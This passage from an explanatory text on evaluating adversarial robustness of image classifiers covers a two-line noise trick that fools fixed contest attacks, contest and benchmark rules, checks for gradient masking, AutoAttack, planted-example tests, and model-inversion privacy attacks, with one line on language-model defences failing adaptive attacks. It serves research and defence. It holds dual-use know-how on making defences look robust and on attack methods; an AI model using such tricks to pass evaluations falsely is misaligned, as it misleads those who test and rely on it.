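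The noise defeats the boundary attack. This attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph in small steps along the decision boundary. After each step it queries the model, and it keeps the step if the label is still wrong. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the boundary is flat, and the altered image lies a distance $d$ beyond it. The model then misclassifies the image with probability

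$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{0.05}\right).$$

At $d = 0.005$ this is 54%, little better than chance. The attack therefore wrongly keeps some steps and wrongly rejects others, and the model may classify the final image correctly on the next query.

An attacker who knows about the noise can stop further from the boundary. At a distance of $d = 0.15$, the model is wrong 99.9% of the time. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, and spreading that distance evenly over them changes each by about a tenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

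The hard outputs defeat SPSA, which compares the model's outputs on two images. If an ordinary model gives the right class a probability of 90% for one image and 88% for the other, the attacker learns which direction lowers that probability. With the second line in place, both outputs are 1 and the difference is zero. The noise changes the answers only near the boundary. At a distance of 0.25 inside it, or five standard deviations, the model errs about once in 3.5 million queries, so averaging over repeated queries would hardly help.

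An attacker with the code can delete both lines, run PGD on the underlying classifier, and push the result slightly further past the boundary so that it survives the noise. The warm-up round also had a third attack, which rotates and shifts the image. Brown and colleagues point out that this kind of trick does not work against the third attack, because that attack tries every position in a grid.

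### What the proposed rules would prevent

The main contest had a deliberately easy task. A model had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers had no perturbation budget and could submit any image that at least three human judges unanimously considered an obvious bird or bicycle. To stop designers from entering models that always abstained, the rules required perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

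Defenders had to release their trained weights and the code for training and using the model. This rule would have exposed the denoiser and stopped designers from releasing code without weights.

The code had to be readable and use one of four common software libraries. A review board could reject entries that were obfuscated or exceptionally hard to reproduce. Each defence also had to run in a Docker container, a package that includes all the software a program needs, to prevent failures caused by outdated libraries. It had to process at least one image per minute on a specified graphics card, so that a designer could not make attacks impractical just by making the model very slow.

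One confident mistake on a valid image would break a defence, so a single strong attack could eliminate a leading entry. This had been impossible under the 2017 averaging rule.

Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers "staked" it by offering a reward for breaking it. The 90 days would give attackers time to read the code and design an adaptive attack. The other half was for the attackers. The organisers would publish each week's adversarial images, and teams that broke the same defence in the same week would share its reward.

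Rewards matter because open models are of little use if nobody attacks them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier website, RobustML, which collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to test them. Too few people volunteered, so the site could not give a full picture of which defences worked.

A team could also put up the reward for breaking its own defence as a stake, which it would get back if nobody succeeded. This seems likely to discourage weak entries unless the prize is much larger than the stake. With a $1,000 stake and a $10,000 prize, a team would expect to profit if it thought its defence had more than a one in eleven chance of surviving. Even then, the stake would give others a financial reason to look for weaknesses.

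The rules allowed gradient masking, so attackers would still have had to find a way round it. The rules also allowed randomness, but the organisers planned to repeat every attack before awarding the final prize, which would have given a random model another chance to make a mistake. A defence that survived could still have had adversarial examples that nobody found in 90 days.

### The main contest apparently never took place

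Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced the warm-up on 13 September 2018. The main contest was to follow once someone had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. The scoreboard in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the project's web page, lists these leading entries and undefended baselines for birds and bicycles:

| Model | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack | Open source |
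|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% | No |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% | Yes |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% | Yes |

The figures give accuracy on the 80% of images on which each model is most confident. Adding the two lines to the undefended model in the third row would presumably have raised its SPSA and boundary scores to about 100%, equalling the second-placed entry against SPSA and beating it against the boundary attack. Its score against rotations would probably have been a little below 92%, because outputs of only ones and zeros can't be used to rank images by confidence.

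The two leading entries used adversarial training and may well have been robust, but the scoreboard could not establish this. Anyone could download the first model and attack it properly, but the second was not open source, and the warm-up did not require it to be.

In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the main contest, according to a copy of the page held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* includes a question from about 2021 titled "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and another from about a year later about the project's status. Brown and colleagues' published code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a record updated in December 2025. None of these records includes a result from a main contest.

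The rules therefore remain an untested proposal. Nobody knows whether designers would have accepted them, whether the rewards would have attracted enough skilled attackers, or whether any defence would have lasted 90 days.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was less open. Its models classified 64 × 64 pixel photographs into 200 classes. As in 2017, attackers submitted programs and the organisers ran them. This time each program could send a model up to 1,000 images of its own for every photograph it attacked, and received only a label for each. The defence track had 352 participants.

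The organisers withheld gradients and confidence scores because, as *Adversarial Vision Challenge* explains, defenders can easily mask both. A defence therefore gained nothing directly from misleading gradients, since no attacker saw them. Further rules dealt with other tricks:

- A model had to give the same answer to the same image every time, which excluded noise drawn afresh for each query.
- It had to treat every image separately, without remembering earlier ones. Otherwise it could have stored the original photographs and recognised the altered versions when they arrived.
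- If a model failed to classify a valid image, the organisers counted the image as adversarial. A designer could not protect a model by making it crash on suspicious inputs.
- Each answer had to take no more than 40 milliseconds.

The first rule leaves a loophole. A designer can calculate the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same noise but changing one pixel value changes the noise completely. The model is then deterministic, yet its decision boundary is as jagged as if the noise were random. An attacker could average over many nearly identical images, but would soon use up 1,000 queries.

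The scoring was closer to a worst case than it had been in 2017. For each photograph $x_i$, the organisers took the smallest successful alteration found by any of the five best attacks, and then the median over all photographs:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{median}_i\ \min_{j}\ \|A_j(x_i)-x_i\|_2.$$

A single strong attack could lower a model's score considerably. Attack programs were scored only against the five best models, so teams had good reason to study those five.

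However, the median doesn't reflect how badly a model does on its weakest images. Suppose one model's smallest adversarial changes on five photographs are 0, 0, 5, 6 and 7, and another model's are all 4. The first wins with a score of 5, although it misclassifies two photographs without any attack. Those two errors would have eliminated it under the rule that disqualifies a model for a single confident mistake.

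A thousand labels give an attacker very little information about an image with 12,288 pixel values, so most of the successful teams relied on substitute models. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the non-targeted attack track, took directions from eleven substitutes and used the queries to find how far to move in each. Directions from adversarially trained substitutes worked better. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second, cut the search to 300 numbers by choosing a 10 × 10 pixel pattern and enlarging it. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, second in the targeted track, favoured smooth alterations because the 2017 winners had used denoisers and random transformations, which tend to remove fine detail.

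All three leading defences used adversarial training, and two of the teams behind them also won attack tracks, probably because a team that can train a robust model can also use it as a substitute when attacking other teams' robust models. Secrecy is less useful to a defender whose rivals can guess her design than it was to the team that built the denoiser.

To be eligible for the final scoring, teams had to release their code. Attackers could not use this code for white-box attacks during the contest, because attacks and defences had the same deadline, 1 November 2018, and the proposal for the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* says the organisers would open the code repositories at the end. Other researchers could use the code to check the winners afterwards.

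The organisers themselves ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to the models. They report that the winners kept only a small part of their advantage over the baseline models in this test. Much of the improvement measured in the contest therefore depended on the attackers' limited access. They also conclude that the owner of a deployed system should not consider it safe just because its internals are hidden or it limits queries.

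### RobustBench's entry conditions

RobustBench is a permanent ranking with no deadline. The organisers test each model themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, so they need to exclude models on which a fixed set is likely to fail. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The model's gradients must in general not be zero. Otherwise the tester has to use gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or find a substitute derivative for that particular defence.
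2. The output must be deterministic. Averaging over random draws does not always give a strong enough attack, and researchers define robust accuracy differently for random models.
3. The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing a gradient through the search is difficult or very expensive.

These conditions would probably exclude six of the seven conference defences from 2018 that relied on obfuscated gradients. They would admit both defences that used adversarial training without masking.

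The conditions also exclude methods that may be sound. Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, but it fails the second condition as usually implemented. Defences that adapt the model to each new image fail the third. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their restrictions may bias the ranking. But they argue that a reliable test matters more than admitting every defence and risking drastically overestimating robustness, and they promise to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded types.

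The diffusion purifier DiffPure supports their answer. Its original score of 70.64% under AutoAttack would have put it above the leading CIFAR-10 model, at 66.56%, in the edition of RobustBench that Croce and colleagues describe. Stronger attacks later brought DiffPure below 50%. Still, a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it is weak, and the top entry may not be the best defence available, because the benchmark's conditions exclude some defences.

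The conditions don't exclude all masking. The k-Winners-Take-All defence met all three, even though its designers had masked its gradients on purpose. They had reported 52.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Without its one gradient-free attack, AutoAttack would have left the figure more than ten points higher. When Croce and colleagues ran that attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks, and the ranking shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

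Designers must publish a paper and give the organisers their weights, but they can ask for the weights to stay private. Croce and colleagues had ranked 63 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, and anyone could download 39 of them from the project's own collection. If a model's weights are not public anywhere, readers have to rely on the organisers' test.

The three sets of rules thus deal with different kinds of obscurity:

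| Rules | Misleading gradients | Unreadable code | Withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples (main contest, as proposed) | Allowed, but attackers can study the cause | A review board rejects the entry | Attackers receive the code and weights |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | No direct benefit, since attackers see only labels | No effect on the score, since attackers see no code | Attackers get 1,000 labels per image |
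| RobustBench | Entry conditions exclude the most common causes | Designers must supply a model that runs | Organisers receive the weights, and outsiders often do |

### The costs of openness

A company that publishes its model lets competitors copy it and lets attackers test attacks on an exact replica of its product. Contests that require publication will probably attract mostly academic models. The organisers of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest seem to have considered an exception, since Ecosyste.ms lists a proposed change titled "Add 'closed defense' option to contest proposal".

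There is little evidence on how many entrants such rules deter. The Adversarial Vision Challenge required teams to release their code and had 352 participants in its defence track, compared with 187 people in the 2017 contest. But interest in the subject was growing quickly, and releasing code after the deadline is a smaller sacrifice than giving it to rivals while they can still use it.

Some compromises let designers keep their models secret for a time or from most people. Mądry and colleagues released their weights only after the first stage of their challenges. RobustBench accepts weights in confidence. An organiser could go further and let a few outside attackers study a confidential model, rewarding any who break it. The result would depend on how good those attackers were, and nobody else could check their work.

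Readability is harder to judge than access. Brown and colleagues left that judgement to a review board, whose members would have to withdraw from decisions about their own colleagues' work. The board could also stake a well-known defence even if it was hard to run, so it might have tolerated worse code from an entrant with a published conference paper. A strict readability rule would probably have excluded most of the published code that Carlini and colleagues collected for *AutoAdvExBench*, though designers competing for a prize would presumably take more care.

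Organisers could replace some of this judgement with a technical requirement, such as a single function that takes an image and returns the model's raw scores. Attackers would then not have to build one from research code. But a defence can easily satisfy a format rule without helping attackers. The 2018 warm-up required each model to return two numbers per image, and the two-line defence complied by returning a 1 and a 0.

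The organisers of the two 2018 contests disagreed about whether open models are realistic. Brown and colleagues called full access a realistic assumption about attackers. The organisers of the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* thought that testing with access to gradients was useful for measuring robustness but did not represent a realistic security scenario. The second view is more accurate for the many real attackers who can only send inputs and see a decision. Real services can also use protections these contests forbid. A company can store earlier queries and block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical images, while a model in the Adversarial Vision Challenge could not retain any image after processing it.

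Organisers should therefore choose rules based on what they want to measure. If they want to know whether a model has adversarial examples, withholding it only makes the answer less reliable. If they want to know how long a service can resist attackers, they should test the whole service, including its query limits and monitoring. They should also run a white-box test, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the protection would remain if the model leaked.

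## Tests that separate masking from robustness

If a model keeps high accuracy under a white-box attack such as PGD, it can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. To find out which, a tester can compare several attacks, plant an adversarial example and see whether her attack finds it, or look for a proof that no adversarial example exists.

### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest a white-box attack is not working properly:

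- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack could take FGSM's single step and stop, so a well-run search should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where the loss no longer rises.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can use every black-box method, so she should never do worse. Attacks that don't use the model's gradient often win when that gradient is misleading.
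- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not succeed on every image. Without a limit, the attacker can replace any image with a picture of something else, so true robust accuracy is zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. Random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, so even 100,000 random points within the budget should find nothing where a gradient attack has failed.
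- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. It permits every change that a smaller one does and many more, so success should increase clearly.

The table applies these signs to three imaginary models. All the figures are invented, and each shows the accuracy that remains under attack.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 56% | 48% | 66% |
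| PGD, 8/255 | 50% | 62% | 57% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 21% | 62% | 33% |
| PGD, no limit | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Transfer from an undefended model, 8/255 | 81% | 41% | 46% |
| 100,000 random points per image, 8/255 | 84% | 58% | 86% |

Model A shows none of the signs and model B shows all five. Model B's accuracy was 58% under random search and 62% under PGD, so on at least 4 of every 100 images, random search fooled the model where PGD had failed. Model C shows only one sign, but this is enough to prove that PGD missed adversarial examples on at least 11 of every 100 images. Its robust accuracy is at most 46%.

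A warning sign shows that the attack is failing, but the cause may be the attack's settings. An attack that takes ten steps of 2/255 cannot move a pixel value by more than 20/255, so it may fail even with an unlimited budget only because it stops too soon. The fifth sign is also a matter of degree, because true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget but may stay level over a range of small budgets on a very easy task.

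Real results are often less clear than the invented ones. Gomes looked for most of these signs in CIFAR-10 networks, including the four below. Gradient clipping is a training method that shortens large weight updates.

| Attack | Trained with PGD | Gradient clipping | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
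| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5% | 11.5% | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy with no limit on the alterations, when true robust accuracy would be zero. Feature Scatter passed that test, and SPSA beat PGD against it by only half a point, which is too small a gap to mean much. The main reason to suspect it was that doubling the budget lowered its accuracy by only six points. The network trained with gradient clipping showed none of these signs, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, although PGD had already shown that the network was weak.

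Gomes therefore also treats a large gap in accuracy between a one-step attack and stronger ones as a sign of masking. The accuracy of the network trained with gradient clipping fell from 54.0% under FGSM to 11.5% under PGD, while that of the network trained with PGD fell only from 35.0% to 29.5%.

### A noisy defence that passed

Designers of randomised defences began to use the five signs as a checklist. If a defence showed none of them, they concluded that masking was not the main source of its robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so. *Obfuscated Gradients* had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues looked for a defence that would prove this by masking gradients without showing the signs.

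They chose an existing method, Parametric Noise Injection, which Rakin and colleagues had published in 2019. In its standard form it adds fresh noise to the network's weights each time it classifies an image:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights in the layer. The factor $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise, and the network learns it during adversarial training. According to the paper that introduced it, the method shows none of the five signs.

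Popovic and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to train networks with and without the noise. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 100 classes and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. They attacked all the networks with ten steps of PGD from five starting points, then attacked the noisy ones again with EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws. The table gives the results for versions with one value of $\alpha$ per layer.

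| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

For ResNet-50 at 4/255, the noise made the network easier to fool, although it had seemed to add about ten points of robustness. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested. The comparison is fair even though EOT was used only on the noisy networks, because averaging over random draws changes nothing in a deterministic network.

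The five signs probably didn't reveal this because the noise weakened PGD without disabling it. PGD still beat FGSM by more than ten points on the noisy ResNet-50, so the iterative attack seemed to work. The signs are better at revealing attacks that fail badly than attacks that find most adversarial examples but not all.

Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five tests on their own, larger networks, which leaves a gap in the experiment. They relied on the original paper's report that the method passes. Adversarial training kept the networks fairly robust under EOT, so only the claimed benefit of the noise disappeared. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that even the longer list may miss some masking.

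### Attacks that do without gradients

SPSA estimates the gradient from the difference between the model's outputs at $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$, where $v$ is a random pattern of plus and minus ones. If $\delta$ is small, a single estimate for pixel value $i$ is roughly

$$\hat g_i \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k\ne i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k}\,v_k v_i .$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. The second is the sum of all the other slopes with random signs, which slowly averages to zero over many patterns. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the noise in an estimate from one pattern is about 55 times the slope. With 256 patterns, the number Gomes used, the noise is still about 3.5 times the slope, and the estimate has the right sign for only 61% of the pixel values.

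SPSA is therefore weaker than PGD on a model with useful gradients, as in the first column of Gomes's table, where the model kept 39.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.5% under PGD. If SPSA beats PGD, that is good evidence of masking, but failing to beat PGD does not show that the gradients are fine, because SPSA may have been too weak to expose the problem.

Because SPSA compares outputs at points some distance apart, it works without a derivative and ignores bumps much narrower than $\delta$. It fails if the two outputs are identical, as they are when a defence returns only ones and zeros. Random outputs also disturb the comparison. If the loss has a broad false peak, SPSA climbs the same peak as PGD. This may have happened with Feature Scatter, where the two attacks agreed to within half a point and both overestimated robust accuracy by at least 28 points.

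Decision-based attacks, such as the boundary attack, use only the predicted label, so masking the gradients or probabilities does not affect them directly. Some locate the decision boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the original image and one that the model already gets wrong. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. These attacks can estimate the boundary's direction from the labels of many nearby points, instead of trying random steps along the boundary as the boundary attack does.

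These attacks exposed the false robustness of the differentially private networks that had resisted PGD. But they need many queries and can end at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. Noise near the boundary also disrupts them, as in the two-line defence against the contest warm-up.

### AutoAttack

A tester who chooses her own attack settings may choose them badly, or stop looking once she has a result she likes. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail on it:

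1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) does the same with a loss that does not depend on the size of the logits.
3. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. It approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves towards the nearest point on it, and keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.
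4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error.

The DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the gap that the attacker wants to close. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any common factor. If the logits are 500, 0 and −500 and the first class is correct, the loss is −500/1000, or −0.5. Dividing all three logits by 100 gives −5/10, which is the same. The enormous logits that defeat the cross-entropy after defensive distillation therefore do no harm here. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when it errs. It requires at least three classes, so a tester needs another loss for a model that only answers yes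 or no.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

Each tool has its own blind spots:

| Tool | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Needs no derivative and ignores very narrow bumps in the loss | Outputs of only ones and zeros, random outputs, broad false peaks |
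| Decision-based attacks | Need only labels | Noise near the boundary, adversarial examples that take too many queries to find |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Adjusts its own step size | Very large logits, missing or misleading gradients |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | Unaffected by the scale of the logits | Missing, random or imbalanced gradients |
| FAB | Looks for a small alteration instead of a high loss | Missing or misleading gradients |
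| Square Attack | Works when gradients are useless | Random outputs, adversarial examples that random patches rarely produce |

Three of AutoAttack's four parts depend on gradients, so only Square Attack effectively tests a defence that fully masks them. The attacks are also fixed rather than tailored to each defence, so they do not account for a detector that rejects suspicious images unless the tester builds the detector into the model under attack. AutoAttack therefore works best as a minimum standard, and a tester who suspects masking still needs an adaptive attack.

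### Planting an adversarial example

When several attacks are compared, they may all fail for the same reason, and nobody knows in advance whether an adversarial example exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) solves this by changing the model so that one certainly does. If an attack cannot find an adversarial example in the changed model, its failure on the original is little evidence of robustness.

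Their binarisation test uses the fact that most classifiers consist of a long chain of layers $f^*$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a simple last layer, which turns the features into class scores. For each test image $x$, the tester takes the following steps:

1. Draw random images close to $x$, at distances below $\xi\varepsilon$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\xi = 0.5$ and a budget of 8/255, no pixel value moves by as much as 4/255.
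2. Draw other random images exactly at the edge of the budget.
3. Compute the features of all these images with the original layers $f^*$.
4. Train a new last layer that outputs 0 for the inner images and 1 for those at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
5. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from $x$.

The new model classifies $x$ as 0 and every image drawn at the edge as 1, so each of those images is an adversarial example within the budget. It keeps all the original layers except the last, so it also keeps most of whatever was masking the gradients. The tester also rescales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because very large logits can stop an attack by themselves.

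The test could be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries to the model. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is strong.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an example that the detector normally rejects. An attack that passes only one version is probably ignoring the detector.

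Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. These stronger attacks passed the test, so it doesn't simply reject every attack on a difficult defence.

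Passing the test does not prove that the attack is strong enough, because the new last layer makes a different decision from the original one and its adversarial examples may be easier to find. The test also works less well for some designs. A classifier based on nearest neighbours needs a new nearest-neighbour rule instead of a new layer, and for some classifiers based on generative models a suitable replacement may be impossible. The test's main advantage is that it works for any kind of attack, because it checks only whether the attack succeeds.

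### Indicators of attack failure

A failed binarisation test does not reveal what went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, monitor the attack while it runs and link each of six problems to a measurable symptom and a remedy:

| Problem | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unstable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
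| Noisy gradients | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| A fault in the attack's code | The last image fails, but an earlier one in the search fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Too few or too small steps | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| An attack that ignores part of the defence | The image fools the attacker's simplified copy but not the real model | Include every component |
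| A search stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even without a limit on alterations | Change the loss |

For noisy gradients, the tester draws 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the image. With $L_0$ for the loss at the image and $L_i$ for the loss at each point, she computes

$$V = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

and raises an alarm if $V$ is at least 0.1. This might catch the noise in Popovic's networks, since their loss varies even when the image stays the same, but only if it varies by 10% or more.

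Faults in widely used attack software could make the measured robust accuracy too high, even for a model with perfect gradients. PGD can find an adversarial example, step past it and finish at a harmless image. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks, returned the last image instead of the adversarial one. AutoAttack had a related problem in transfer attacks. If it failed on the attacker's own model, it returned the original image, although the failed attempt might still have fooled the target.

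They re-tested seven defences and reported that checking for these symptoms would have led the designers to a correct evaluation. They also concluded that the published claims for six other models from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable. They applied the method to two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords as well.

Two of the remedies still need an expert, because a program can detect that an attack is stuck or ignores part of a defence, but someone has to design a better loss. If no symptoms appear, that proves only that these six problems are absent. Pintor and colleagues compare the tests to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

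### Kernel machines

In 2026 researchers used one of these checks on an older kind of model. A kernel machine classifies an image by its similarity $K(x,x_i)$ to each training image $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i).$$

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel machines with neural networks and found that the kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbation budget grew. To check for masking, the researchers attacked the models with both PGD and SPSA. SPSA was the weaker attack for most models, as expected when gradients are not masked.

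The exception was a group of random feature classifiers, which approximate the similarity function with a sum of random waves to save computation. The table compares one of them with a kernel machine that computes the same function, the Laplacian kernel, exactly. Both classify handwritten Japanese characters from the KMNIST dataset.

| Budget | Exact kernel, PGD | Exact kernel, SPSA | Random waves, PGD | Random waves, SPSA |
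|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 89.87% | 90.27% | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 82.89% | 88.32% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 60.43% | 83.66% | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 40/255 | 11.37% | 69.24% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

SPSA shows that the model with random waves is hardly robust at 20/255, although under PGD alone the waves seem to make it far more robust at large perturbation budgets.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the very high-frequency waves that the Laplacian kernel often produces. A wave of frequency $\omega$ never changes the output by more than its height, but its slope grows in proportion to $\omega$. A few high-frequency waves can therefore dominate the gradient while having little effect on the classification. SPSA divides the difference between two outputs by $2\delta$, so a wave of height 1 can contribute at most $1/\delta$ to the estimated slope. With $\delta = 0.01$ and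 $\omega = 10{,}000$, the true slope can reach 10,000, but the SPSA estimate cannot exceed 100. The Gaussian kernel rarely produces such high frequencies, and SPSA did not beat PGD on the classifiers that use it.

The study is convincing about the model that failed the check but less so about the models that passed. Yadav and colleagues write that SPSA's weakness confirms the absence of masking, but PGD and SPSA can agree and both be wrong, as happened with Feature Scatter. All their main attacks also used the cross-entropy loss, and they used only one of AutoAttack's four parts. Some of their results are surprisingly good and should be checked with the full AutoAttack and a binarisation test. For example, a Gaussian kernel machine without adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network.

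### Privacy that came from a fixed attack

The same mistake occurs in privacy tests. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with a face-recognition model's weights tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. The attacker adjusts the input $z$ of an image generator $G$ until the model confidently recognises $G(z)$ as a particular person. A separate classifier then judges whether the reconstruction resembles that person. The measured leakage is a lower bound, because a better attack might recover more.

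Researchers have usually tested defences with one attack, PPA, at its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the models and the generator but made two simple changes to PPA, raising the learning rate tenfold and replacing the loss. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the separate classifier matched to the right person, for the FaceScrub collection and the ResNet-152 network.

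| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Trap-MID leaked more under the stronger attack than the undefended model had under the standard attack. The changes raised measured leakage for 25 of 26 combinations of model and data across two face datasets.

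One of the new losses avoids a problem similar to the one in defensive distillation. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the target person's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that person, so it vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. Smith and colleagues changed the target from 1 to about 1.05, which makes the gradient about $p-1.05$. This never reaches zero, so the attack can keep improving the face after the model is confident.

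NegLS still leaked less than the undefended model under the stronger attack, and on the other face dataset its measured leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Measured leakage also depends on the classifier used to judge the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, an ordinary judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of the same images. Part of the model's apparent privacy therefore came from the measurement rather than the attack.

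When researchers re-tested language-model defences in 2025 using attacks adapted to each one, most failed, even where the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks.

### What a proof can settle

These tests can reveal a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. A certified bound avoids this problem by proving that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer. The proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet and remains valid even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

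A linear model is the simplest example, because the largest shift an attacker can cause in its score is known exactly. In the invented case of 150,000 pixel values, that shift was 10.5. If the correct class leads by more than 10.5, the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

A verifier for a neural network starts with the range of each pixel value and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst combination of the final ranges, the image is safe. The method doesn't use gradients, so masking them cannot distort the result.

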